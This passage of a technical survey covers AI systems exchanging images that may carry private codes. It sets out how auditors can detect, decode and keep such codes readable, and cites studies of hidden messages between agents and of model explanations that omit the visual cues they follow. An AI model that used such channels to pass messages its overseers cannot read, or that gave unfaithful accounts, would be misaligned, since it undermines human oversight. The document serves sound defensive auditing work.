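Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision and Language*, built a method called CRAFT on a codebook with 16,384 entries. If z is the encoder's embedding for one patch and c_k is entry number k, the encoder selects

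i = the value of k that minimizes ‖z − c_k‖

and the language model receives c_i in place of z. Choosing one entry conveys at most log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits. In one picture of a Chihuahua on a white background, most of the background patches became entry 11745, while the dog was represented by rarer entries such as 5825.

Retraining a vision encoder, for example to recognize plant diseases, normally shifts its embeddings, and every language model that uses it then needs adjusting. CRAFT avoids this by training the encoder to make better selections from a fixed codebook, so the language models can stay as they are. Wu and colleagues adapted encoders to ten sets of images and questions with the help of a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. They then connected the encoders to five language models without further training.

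| Language model | Original encoder | Adapted encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 37% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 60% |
| VILA-U-7B | 55% | 61% |

All five models improved on average, though the largest, VILA-U-7B, got worse at identifying flowers and dog breeds. Wu and colleagues had trained the four Qwen models to use VILA-U's codebook, so all five models shared a vocabulary before the encoder changed. The vocabulary also had to be large. In a test on five of the image sets, keeping only a tenth of its entries reduced average accuracy from 77 to 32 per cent.

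The numbering of the entries is a convention, since renumbering them for every system at once would change nothing. *Multimodal Semantic Communication using Shared and Unique Representation Decomposition* (2026) describes a transmission system that sends only the numbers. Both ends need identical codebooks, or the receiver would look up the wrong entries. Some image generators also produce pictures as sequences of codebook entries, so in principle a generator could send the numbers to a reader with the same codebook without drawing the picture. Wu and colleagues tested only encoders that read existing pictures.

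### Text drawn as pictures

Converting a long document into an image can shorten a model's input, because an image token can cover a patch of a page with several words on it, while a text token usually covers a word or part of one. *AgentOCR* (2026) applies this to an agent's memory by converting the record of its past actions into an image, which the agent reads at the next step.

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, measured how accurately a model can recover text compressed into image tokens. Their model turns a page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 256 image tokens. It read back the text with 97 per cent precision when the page held fewer than ten text tokens per image token, and with about 60 per cent precision when it held twenty. Some of this accuracy came from guessing words from context. When Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, scrambled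 the text so that context no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell from about 90 to 20 per cent.

The savings are smaller for general-purpose models that have to reason about what they read. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, tested four of them, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at settings that kept most of their accuracy. Pictures cut the input by a factor of 1.13 to 1.97, but the models then wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much while reasoning. As a result, on questions about long articles, pictures were cheaper than text for two models and more expensive for the other two. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, could copy out 98.7 per cent of the words, so illegible text wasn't the main problem.

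People can also read these pages if the type is large enough, so they are ordinary pictures of writing rather than a private code. They do give AI systems a reason to exchange pictures and to fit more into each one. If developers trained the drawing program and the reader together, the writing might gradually stop resembling familiar letters, as happened with Simon's invented scripts. The writing in *AgentOCR* can't change this way because its drawing program follows fixed rules and uses ordinary fonts.

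### Codes that engineers built

Vision Wormhole and CRAFT show that a common visual interface between AI systems is feasible and often useful, but not that one would arise unprompted. In both cases, engineers decided to create a code, chose its format and trained the components to use it. The models didn't develop the code through repeated exchange, as players in a signalling game do.

Vision Wormhole provides some evidence against a common code appearing by itself. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same 1,000 captions and tried to match each model's message to the other's message for the same caption. The two models' codecs had the same design and the same kind of training, but without the fitted maps, the closest match was correct 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. With the maps, it was correct 10 per cent of the time, although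 the researchers had used the same captions to fit the maps.

The method also requires a program to change the numbers inside a model in order to write into its image tokens. Most systems don't have that access, which is available with openly released models but not through an ordinary chat interface. Two commercial assistants that exchange image files are limited to the image tokens that an actual picture would produce. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether any picture could carry one of their messages.

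## How to test whether exchanged images carry a code

When two AI systems have exchanged images without being given a code, an auditor has to find out whether a code has developed. The auditor needs a log of the images and their subjects, a way to show the receiver other images, and copies of both models saved before the exchange began. With these, the auditor can run five tests based on the three conditions for a code.

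| Test | Result that supports a code | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the images among rounds | Accuracy falls, and answers follow the substituted image | The receiver ignores the images, or needs an image but not a particular one |
| Compare partner and outsider on exchanged and ordinary images | The partner's lead is larger on exchanged images | The images work as ordinary pictures, or the outsider is just a weaker reader |
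| Replace an image with an ordinary picture of the same subject | The receiver behaves differently | The visible subject is the whole message |
| Pair the sender with a copy of the receiver from before the exchange | The copy does worse than the partner | The partner's lead comes from its vision encoder or original training |
| Repeat the exchange and mix senders and receivers from different runs | Mixed pairs do worse than original pairs | These models could only have arrived at these signs |

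### Signalling and listening

For exchanged images to work as a code, they have to give the receiver information, and the receiver has to use it. Checking the log for a relation between images and subjects tests only the first condition. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call such a relation positive signalling and distinguish it from positive listening, which means that a message changes what the receiver does. For example, a generator that adds blue stripes whenever the subject is a ship is signalling, but the receiver isn't listening if it takes its answers from accompanying text and would give the same ones without the picture.

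Lowe and colleagues found that signalling, where a network's messages predict its own next action, can arise even when the messages have no effect on the receiver. In their experiment, two networks exchanged messages and then each chose an action in a game whose payoffs changed at random every round. In the smallest version of the game, the mutual information between a network's message and its next action was 0.202, where 0 would mean no relation. The researchers then trained new networks but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages could no longer influence the receiver, but their mutual information with the sender's next action was still 0.198.

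The relation between messages and actions was a by-product of the networks' design. Each network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so whatever distinguished one action from another also tended to distinguish the messages. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028. Similarly, a model that both plans an action and draws a picture might reveal its plans in the picture by accident.

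Even when the real messages arrived, they mostly didn't affect what the networks did. In 89 per cent of the smallest games, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver's choice. Both networks could see the payoffs, and the payoffs alone predicted the other network's action about as well as the payoffs and the message together.

A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), points out that success in a referential game depends on communication, so a high score is evidence of listening. Agents that exchange pictures while doing other work need a direct test of listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening, which means that messages affect the receiver's behaviour, a relatively weak demand. A receiver that reacts to one message in a hundred would meet it, so an auditor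 should measure how much the receiver's success depends on the images.

### Shuffling the images

The most direct test of listening is to give the receiver the wrong picture:

1. The auditor takes a set of finished rounds and reassigns the images, so that every round gets an image made for a different subject.
2. The receiver answers each round again, starting from the state it was in before the original image arrived.
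3. The auditor compares its accuracy with the right and wrong images, and counts how often it names the subject of the substituted image.

A recurring motif fails this test, because swapping one lighthouse for another changes nothing.

Lowe and colleagues warn against the seemingly simpler test of removing the image altogether. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so a receiver might do badly with a blank message even if the real ones contained nothing useful. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found a clear case of this in LatentMAS, a system whose language-model agents pass on their internal working memory in place of text. On medical exam questions, replacing the memory with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 percentage points. Replacing it with the memory from a different question lowered the score by 0.4 points, which could easily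 be chance. The receiver needed a well-formed memory, but it hardly mattered which one. Testing with a blank image could similarly mislead an auditor into concluding that the exchanged images carry a code.

Comparing results with and without messages can also hide two opposite effects. When Zhang and Emu tested a small Qwen model on school mathematics, messages lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point. But messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.17 points, so having the right content raised accuracy by 5.17 points relative to having the wrong content.

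The pattern is much clearer when the receiver depends on the sender's message. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues split the facts needed for science questions between two agents and trained a channel through which they could pass internal states. The receiver answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly with the proper message, 72.6 per cent with no message and 46.8 per cent with a message about another question. In a simpler task, the researchers changed a fact that only the sender knew. The receiver changed its answer 89 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of the time it gave the answer the new fact implied. The researchers trained the channel for this purpose, so it isn't a code that the agents developed themselves.

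If shuffling has no effect, the receiver may not have needed the message, or the channel may not work. Cheng and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the sender made-up facts that the receiver couldn't know. With the right memory, a Qwen receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly, compared with 24 per cent when the memory contained only irrelevant facts. When it got the memory from another question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched that memory. The channel therefore worked, and the receiver hadn't needed it for the exam questions. But in other systems, needing the message didn't guarantee that it helped. In the same test, the right message raised accuracy by about 9 points over a mismatched one in a system called KVComm, and made no reliable difference in another called C2C.

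An auditor of images can borrow this idea by training copies of the models to use a known code, such as stripes for ships. If the tests miss that code, finding nothing in the original models doesn't show that they have no code. The auditor also needs to decide beforehand how small an effect would count as none. Cheng and colleagues set their limit at 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. In all seven of their tests of Qwen models on ordinary benchmarks, they showed that the effect of having the right memory was smaller than that.

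### Partner against outsider

Shuffling the images would confuse a receiver even if they were ordinary photographs, so that test alone can't show that they carry a code. The auditor also has to show the images to an outsider and check whether the outsider learns less from them than the receiver does.

Suppose the task is to pick an image's subject from ten options. The auditor tests a partner and an outsider on both exchanged images and ordinary pictures of the same subjects, with 200 rounds in each of the four conditions.

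| Reader | Exchanged images | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 82% | 90% |
| Outsider | 40% | 85% |
| Partner's lead | 42 points | 5 points |

The quantity of interest is how much larger the partner's lead is on the exchanged images:

excess = (82 − 40) − (90 − 85) = 42 − 5 = 37 points

The ordinary pictures are necessary because the outsider might be worse than the partner at recognizing any image. If the outsider had scored 50 per cent on them instead of 85, the partner would have led by 40 points on pictures that contain no code. The excess would then be 2 points, so the 42-point lead on the exchanged images would not be evidence of a private code.

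Chance could also produce an excess. If p is the accuracy in one condition, the variance of that accuracy over 200 independent rounds is p(1 − p)/200. The variances of the four conditions add up, so the standard error of the excess is

√[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 200] ≈ 0.055

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 11 points, so the excess is probably between 26 and 48 points. This assumes that the rounds are independent. If the sender kept reusing the same ten drawings, the real uncertainty would be larger.

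Both readers score close to 100 per cent on ordinary pictures, which leaves little room for a gap between them. The auditor can check whether this affects the conclusion by comparing odds. On exchanged images, the partner's odds of being right are 82 to 18 and the outsider's are 40 to 60, so the partner's are 6.8 times as high. On ordinary pictures, they are 1.6 times as high. The first ratio is 4.3 times the second, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 9, so the conclusion doesn't depend on measuring the gap in percentage points.

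The excess should also grow over time if the exchange causes it. *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021), an early report on the chair-drawing experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, predicted that viewers would rely on resemblance at first and increasingly on their history with a partner, and the findings fitted the prediction. An auditor can calculate the excess separately for early and late images. A large excess in the very first rounds must have a source other than the exchange.

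### Replacing the picture or the receiver

In the example, the partner does slightly better on ordinary pictures than on exchanged ones. This isn't evidence against a code, because a partner that has learned one can still understand ordinary pictures.

Replacing exchanged images with ordinary pictures is more useful when the exchanged images also look ordinary. Chu and colleagues' CycleGAN maps looked like real maps, and an outsider might have identified the streets in them as well as the partner network did. But if the researchers had substituted a real map of the same streets, the partner would have failed to reproduce the black dots on the white roof. An auditor can make substitutes by having an unrelated generator redraw each image from a description, which should preserve the visible subject and discard faint patterns. The auditor then needs to examine everything the receiver does, because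 a hidden message needn't be about the subject recorded in the log.

To find out why the partner reads the images better, the auditor can pair the sender with a new receiver. The best choice is a copy of the partner from before the exchange, which has the same vision encoder and original training but none of the shared history. If this copy scores 80 per cent on the exchanged images in the example, the partner's advantage would come from its encoder and original training. Tartaglini and colleagues' red heart would probably give this result, since it pushed Claude towards recursion before any game began. If the copy scores around 40 per cent, the encoder and original training can't explain the partner's 82 per cent.

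Zhang and Emu used a related control in which the receiving model writes the message itself. In the mathematics test where the right content made a difference of 5.17 points, the sender's messages were no better than the receiver's own. They therefore found no sign that the useful content had to come from another agent.

Showing that the pairing could have been otherwise takes more work. The auditor has to restart the exchange from the same saved models several times, with different random choices, and then combine the sender from one run with the receiver from another. If the mixed pairs communicate as well as the original ones, the models were probably bound to settle on those signs. Simon's six different scripts and the differing messages of Mahaut and colleagues' separately trained pairs are evidence that the pairings in those studies could have been otherwise. Nobody could restart the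 process for commercial systems that have exchanged pictures on the open web for months, so this condition may remain untested for them.

### Agreement about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found that two agents' representations of images can agree almost perfectly while no longer capturing what the pictures show. Checking whether the agents represent images alike is therefore an unreliable shortcut for an auditor with access to the models' internals.

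Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated Lazaridou and colleagues' referential game with pairs of photographs. The agents received embeddings of the photographs from a vision network trained to recognize objects. They used representational similarity analysis to compare these embeddings with the agents' own. After training, the similarities between images in the sender's and receiver's embeddings correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those in the original embeddings. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original embeddings and −0.27 in the sender's. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

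The researchers then replaced the images with random noise. The agents still chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Agents trained with the two players seeing different pictures of the same things still scored 87 per cent on noise. In more than 99 per cent of noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. This supports the suspicion that the symbols in this game express a comparison between the two inputs rather than a category such as "dog".

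*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that this is unsurprising. An easy way to win such a game is to compute a kind of fingerprint from low-level details, perhaps even individual pixels. The fingerprint identifies a picture without describing it.

*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) showed that a change in training can prevent agents from matching pictures by their exact pixel values. The sender saw one photograph and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the photograph among 128. The change was to give each agent its own copy of the pictures, with random cropping, colour changes and blurring. The pixel values of the two copies would no longer match, but a dog would usually still be recognisable.

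| Pictures in training | Vision network | Success on new photographs | Success on noise | Match between symbols and object labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | no better than chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. The last column is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that symbols and labels match perfectly. Altering the pictures lowered the success rate by about ten points, but it also stopped the agents from being able to communicate about noise. Some of the symbols had a recognizable theme, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, but others were harder to describe, so Dessì and colleagues call the categories only partly interpretable.

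The most successful pair in the table also had the most opaque code, so a high score doesn't show that agents are communicating about visible objects. This pair shared a vision network, which suggests that two copies of one model may be especially prone to such codes. Testing copies of a sender and receiver on noise adds little work to an audit. If they succeed well above chance, they can communicate without recognizable objects. Even if they fail, people may not be able to understand their signs.

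### False alarms

A partner may have become used to the sender's style without learning any signs. If the ordinary pictures are photographs and the exchanged ones are all watercolours, familiarity with watercolours could account for part of the 37 points. Using ordinary pictures in the same style as the exchanged ones removes most of this problem. The auditor can also test the partner on subjects that never came up in the exchange. If its lead is just as large on these, it has probably learned the style rather than signs. The new subjects shouldn't combine familiar parts, because a partner that had learned a visual language could read those too.

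Shared training data can cause a similar false alarm if it leads the sender and receiver to respond to a faint texture that the outsider misses. The copy of the receiver saved before the exchange would respond to the texture too, so it makes a better outsider here than an unrelated model.

Image compression can distort the comparison between partner and outsider in two ways. If the log stores compressed copies, the outsider sees worse images than the partner did. Compression also leaves different traces in a busy harbour than in an empty sky, and a partner could learn to recognize subjects partly by those traces. Saving all the pictures again with the same settings makes the comparison fairer, but it can also destroy a real signal, as ordinary JPEG compression did with CycleGAN's hidden detail. The auditor should therefore test the images both before and after resaving them.

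An auditor who tests 100 pairs of systems at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold should expect about five false positives even if no pair has a code. Cheng and colleagues made their threshold stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. Repeating the test on new images from each flagged pair would also reduce false positives.

### Missed codes

An average can hide a code that the systems rarely use. Suppose the sender draws ordinary pictures in 95 per cent of rounds and uses private signs in the other 5 per cent. Even if the partner understands every sign and the outsider none, the excess is at most 5 points, which is within the margin of 11. With accuracies like those in the example, narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 930 rounds per condition. It may be more efficient to pick images that the partner understood and the outsider didn't, then show them repeatedly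 to fresh copies of both. The auditor has to count only the fresh copies' answers, because the original answers were used to choose the images and will always seem to favour the partner.

An auditor can also miss a code by asking the wrong question. Mihai and Hare's dog-like drawings conveyed which celebrity the sender had seen. If an auditor had asked only which animal the drawings showed, the partner and the outsider would both have answered "dog", and the excess would have been zero.

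Choosing the outsider is the hardest problem. A reader that closely resembles the partner may work out the signs without taking part in the exchange. In the flag game run by Carmeli and colleagues, the informed GPT-4o receiver led an uninformed reader by 45 points when that reader was another GPT-4o, and by 71 when it was Qwen. An auditor who tested only the similar model would underestimate how obscure the messages were to everyone else. Testing only the different model carries another risk, because the auditor might mistake the effects of its weaker vision or different training for evidence of a code.

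The solution is to use several outsiders, including a copy of the partner from before the exchange, models from other developers, and people. If all of them do badly on the exchanged images but well on ordinary ones, the partner has probably learned something from the exchange. If the earlier copy does well and everyone else does badly, the pair hasn't formed a convention. But the pair can still pass messages that people and other models can't read, which may concern the systems' supervisors just as much.

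## How to work out what a visual code means and keep it readable

After tests show that two systems share a code, an auditor still has to work out what it means. The log pairs each image with the subject the sender saw, so the auditor can identify which image features correspond to which features of the subjects. The auditor can then edit the image features to check whether the receiver interprets them the same way.

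### Matching images to subjects

Suppose the log covers four subjects: a blue ship, a red ship, a blue cat and a red cat. Every picture is black on a grey background. Pictures of ships have stripes and pictures of cats have dots. The frame is square for blue subjects and round for red ones. A person would soon spot the pattern in four pictures, but a real log might hold thousands of pictures full of irrelevant detail.

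Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate the search for messages made of symbols:

1. The program groups the messages by one property of the subject, such as its kind.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where the symbol never changes.
3. It discards positions where the symbol is the same in every group.
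4. It lists the remaining symbols, alone or in combination, as candidate signs for that property.

If we treat pattern, frame and background as positions and group the four pictures by kind, we list stripes for ships and dots for cats. We leave out the frame because it varies within each group, and the background because it is the same in both.

The method excludes a sign that the sender uses for only nine ships out of ten. In one test, Vanderplaetse and colleagues also dropped any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a speaker's messages for a given combination of shapes. That removes noise, but it would also remove a code that the systems use only occasionally. Another limitation is that most pictures don't divide neatly into positions.

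A probe works better on untidy pictures because it can detect a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It is a small model trained to predict a property of the subject from the image, or from the receiver's embedding of it. The auditor trains it on part of the log and tests it on the rest. To measure how well it could do by chance, the auditor also trains it on a log with the subjects shuffled, as Zhang and Emu do when they measure how much an internal message reveals about its sender.

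A successful probe is evidence of signalling but not of listening, since the receiver may rely on something else in the picture.

### Editing images to test a reading

We can test a proposed meaning by editing the picture. If a round frame means "red", then giving the red ship's picture a square frame should make the receiver choose the blue ship. An edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as lightening the background, should leave the choice unchanged. Without that comparison, we couldn't rule out that the receiver switched only because the picture was unfamiliar.

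Zhang and Emu describe a way to measure how much of a message's effect comes from one part of it. They start with a message about the wrong example, restore one part of the right message, and calculate

restored share = (score after restoring the part − score with the wrong message) / (score with the right message − score with the wrong message)

The same calculation would work for pictures. Suppose the score measures how strongly the receiver favours "ship" over "cat", and is 4 for the ship's picture and −2 for the cat's. If putting the ship's stripes into the cat's picture raises the score to 2.5, the stripes account for (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75 of the difference. The shares of different parts needn't add up to 1, since stripes might mean "ship" only inside a square frame.

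The auditor should therefore try each edit on many pictures. When Chu and colleagues transferred the faint pattern for a tree to a different CycleGAN map, it didn't reliably produce a tree, so a reading based on the first map alone would have been wrong.

The sender and receiver may also attach different meanings to the same sign. A sender might draw stripes only for ships, while the receiver takes stripes to mean anything that floats. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies of artificial agents don't check for this as long as the agents coordinate. An auditor needs to change the subject and watch the sender's picture to learn what the sender means by a sign, and to edit the picture and watch the receiver's answer to learn how the receiver reads it.

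### Topographic similarity

An auditor may want to know whether the code has any overall structure before looking for individual signs. Topographic similarity measures whether similar subjects get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) brought the measure from research on language evolution to neural networks. To calculate it, an auditor measures the distance between the subjects in every pair and the distance between their messages, then correlates the two lists of distances.

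We can count the differences between any two of the four pictures, and between their subjects. Two subjects can differ in kind, colour or both, and two pictures can differ in pattern, frame or both. The last column of the table shows a second code, which is the first with the pictures for the red ship and the red cat swapped.

| Pair of subjects | Differences between subjects | Differences between pictures, original code | Differences between pictures, swapped code |
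|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ship, red ship | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue ship, blue cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue ship, red cat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ship, blue cat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ship, red cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cat, red cat | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The original code scores 1 because the distances match exactly. For the swapped code, the distances in each column average 4/3, and the correlation is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5. Researchers usually correlate ranks instead of distances, which gives the same result here.

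Both codes carry the full 2 bits, so a partner could use either one without error. In the swapped code, a square frame still means "blue" and a round one "red", and only the pattern has lost its fixed meaning. A code with a low score can therefore still have readable parts.

Nor does a high score show that it has them. Suppose the sender draws one grey circle for each subject:

- The blue ship is a large circle of medium grey.
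- The red ship is a medium-sized dark circle.
- The red cat is a small circle of medium grey.
- The blue cat is a medium-sized pale circle.

If one step in size counts as much as one step in shade, the circles are √2 steps apart for subjects that differ in one way and 2 steps apart for subjects that differ in two. The score is again 1. But no size or shade stands for a kind or a colour, since a medium-sized circle could be a red ship or a blue cat. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) makes the same point about strings of symbols. A language that joins its symbols in a fixed order can score the same as one that inserts and deletes symbols in no fixed order.

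A sender can also get a fairly high score just by turning embeddings into pictures smoothly, because subjects with similar embeddings will then get similar pictures. This probably happened with Simon's characters for related words.

### Held-out combinations

A more direct way to test whether a code can express new things is to leave some combinations out of the exchange. The systems might communicate about blue ships, red ships and blue cats, and then meet a red cat. If the sender draws dots in a round frame and the receiver understands, the code works beyond the cases it developed on. Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained their agents on 80 combinations of two shapes and a spatial relation, and held back another 20 for testing. *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023) adds harder levels, including one that applies a familiar rule to a property it was never paired with in training.

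With pretrained models, the sender might make an ordinary drawing of a red cat instead of using the code, and any receiver would recognize it. The auditor should therefore check that outsiders still do worse than the partner on the new pictures.

Success on new combinations doesn't prove that the pictures have separate parts. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* found codes that worked perfectly for new combinations without being compositional in any intuitive sense. In *Contrastive Multimodal Learning for Emergence of Graphical Sensory-Motor Communication* (2022), networks drew signs for single features and for pairs of features. Some drawings for a pair resembled the drawings for its two members, and others didn't. Topographic scores ranged from −0.113 to 0.203 in the examples shown. The networks could still do well on new combinations.

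Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether topographic similarity predicts success on unfamiliar items. Across 30 pairs of networks in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023), where receivers had to rebuild the sender's item, the score's rank correlation with that success was 0.81. In *Emergent Communication* (2022), where receivers chose among photographs, improvements in generalization didn't go along with improvements in the score, even when the researchers changed how they measured the distance between photographs. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the score for a code about photographs. An auditor can test recombination directly by moving the round frame from the red ship's picture to the blue cat's and checking whether the receiver chooses the red cat.

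### Fifty features in Vision Wormhole messages

A message made of image tokens has no stripes or frames to edit. Wu and Zhu looked for structure in such messages with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a learned dictionary. They fitted the autoencoder to recorded Vision Wormhole messages that Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B had exchanged while working on nine benchmarks, and left the models and their codecs unchanged.

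A Vision Wormhole message of 1,026 tokens, with 512 numbers per token and 4 bytes per number, takes up 2,052 kilobytes. In the most compressed version, the autoencoder described each token with only four features, using 2 bytes to identify each feature and 2 bytes for its strength. This reduced the message to about 16 kilobytes (1,026 × 4 × 4 bytes), which is 128 times smaller.

The receiver worked almost as well from the rebuilt messages as from the originals, with average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 49.77 per cent compared with 49.85. Wu and Zhu left out two mathematics competitions on which the original system had solved no problems. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the average. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent on one set of science questions and fell from 39.6 to 36.0 per cent on one programming benchmark.

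The dictionary had room for 4,096 features, but only 50 were ever active in a version that allowed 16 per token. Nearly the same features were active on different benchmarks. Wu and Zhu measured the overlap between two benchmarks by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one, and it averaged 0.906.

Wu and Zhu warn against reading this as a small common vocabulary. All the results come from one pair of models, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. The uncertainty on the programming benchmark is about 7.5 points, so a difference of 0.08 in the average means little. Nearly 99 per cent of the dictionary went unused, which can happen when the fitting process collapses onto a few features. About 50 features remained active when the researchers varied the dictionary from 64 to 4,096 entries, so the number probably does not depend on the dictionary's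 size. But the messages might just have a simple numerical structure that any fitting method would find.

Repetition within the messages is another possible explanation. According to Wu and Zhu, the codec concentrates the content in 18 of the 1,026 positions. Sending just those 18 at 2 bytes per number would take 18 kilobytes, so discarding the rest might save almost as much space as the autoencoder did. They didn't test this.

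The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because each benchmark produced between 90 and 1,800 messages, enough for most of the 50 features to appear at least once. Two benchmarks that each used 47 of the 50 features, chosen at random, would have an overlap of about 0.89.

Most importantly for an auditor, Wu and Zhu didn't test how the features affect the receiver. When they removed the features at one position, which holds general statistics about the sender's internal states, the error in the rebuilt message rose 28-fold. But they didn't give the damaged messages to the receiver, so we don't know whether that position, or any single feature, affects its answers.

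### What a count of features tells an auditor

With 50 features, the systems could send far more than 50 messages. There are 230,300 ways to choose four features out of 50, so one token could carry up to 17.8 bits even if the strengths of the features never varied. Eighteen tokens could carry about 320 bits. Counting the features doesn't reveal what the messages mean, just as counting the 26 letters of English doesn't reveal the content of a book.

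Fifty features are few enough to decode one by one. For each feature, an auditor could collect the messages in which it is strongest, guess what their subjects have in common, then strengthen or remove it in other messages and see whether the receiver's answer changes as predicted. Before starting, the auditor should fit the autoencoder several times from different starting points. If each attempt produces a different set of 50, the features come from the fitting process and naming them would be a waste of time.

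### Rewarding pictures that people recognize

Developers could try to keep a code readable as it forms, instead of decoding it afterward. They could reward the sender when a person, and not only its partner, understands the picture. The best evidence that this might work comes from Mihai and Hare's drawing game, where rewarding resemblance made the drawings easier for people to recognize and reduced the partner's success only slightly or not at all.

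That experiment rewarded resemblance as measured by a vision network. Rewarding pictures that people recognize remains a proposal, and it would be slow and expensive because training takes many thousands of games. Developers could replace the people with a frozen vision-language model, but the sender might then learn to make pictures that the model recognizes and people don't.

The reward also has to depend on how well people answer the same question as the partner. Otherwise, pictures like Mihai and Hare's dog-like drawings would earn it. Even then, the reward makes the visible message readable but doesn't rule out a hidden one.

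Liu and colleagues found that drawing the message as written words, which seems like an obvious way to keep it readable, was the least accurate method they tested. The team of Gemma and Qwen took 226 seconds per question with pictures of text, compared with 139 with Vision Wormhole and 392 with ordinary text.

### Requiring a written account

Developers could also require the receiver to write down what it saw in each picture and how that affected its answer. A checker would then compare the account with the picture. But vision-language models' accounts often leave out the visual cues that influence their answers.

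Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added cues that favoured one answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues fairly often, though visual ones less than textual ones. The other models hardly ever mentioned either kind. Some of the written reasoning led towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. An auditor can treat such a switch as a warning sign even when the reasoning doesn't mention a cue.

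Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, added misleading marks to 50 pictures of coloured polygons. A small Qwen model had answered correctly about all 50 without the marks. With the marks, it chose the wrong answer they suggested 44 times, and 40 of those 44 explanations didn't mention them. When the researchers also added a misleading hint in the text, the model chose the suggested answer 49 times. Its explanations mentioned only the text hint in 35 of those cases, only the marks in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. Someone reading these explanations would have noticed that the model was following hints but would usually have missed the visual one. The researchers can't tell whether the model failed to detect the marks or detected them and didn't report them.

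Instructing the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't solve the problem. On 40 polygon pictures with both cues, the instruction cut wrong answers that didn't mention a cue from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the suggested wrong answer 39 times. Across 12 combinations of model and task, such errors became more common in seven, less common in three and stayed the same in two.

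Checking the account against the picture catches a different kind of failure. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps of an account that describe the image from those that reason about it. Another model judges whether each description is accurate, and the system rewrites the inaccurate ones. This reduced false descriptions without making the final answers less accurate. But a code would pass this check, because "three blue stripes on a white background" is an accurate description of the picture even if the picture means "ship".

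A stricter check is to give the receiver the account instead of the picture. If the receiver then does worse, the account left out something it was using from the picture. The account could also become a code itself. In Denamganaï's example, words are swapped in a way that a partner can undo but a person misreads. People or unrelated models would therefore need to read the accounts too.

For channels that carry internal states, Liu suggests a short text summary cryptographically linked to the hidden message, with a record of which model sent it and in which session. The link would reveal whether anyone had altered the message in transit, but not whether the summary and the hidden message mean the same thing. The combined scheme is only a proposal.

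### Training for sufficient visual evidence

One experiment did make visual evidence more informative to an outside model. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason. On a test of fine visual detail, replacing the enlarged parts with the wrong regions lowered the accuracy of two existing models by only 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, while putting mistakes into their written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The models' answers therefore depended little on the enlarged pictures.

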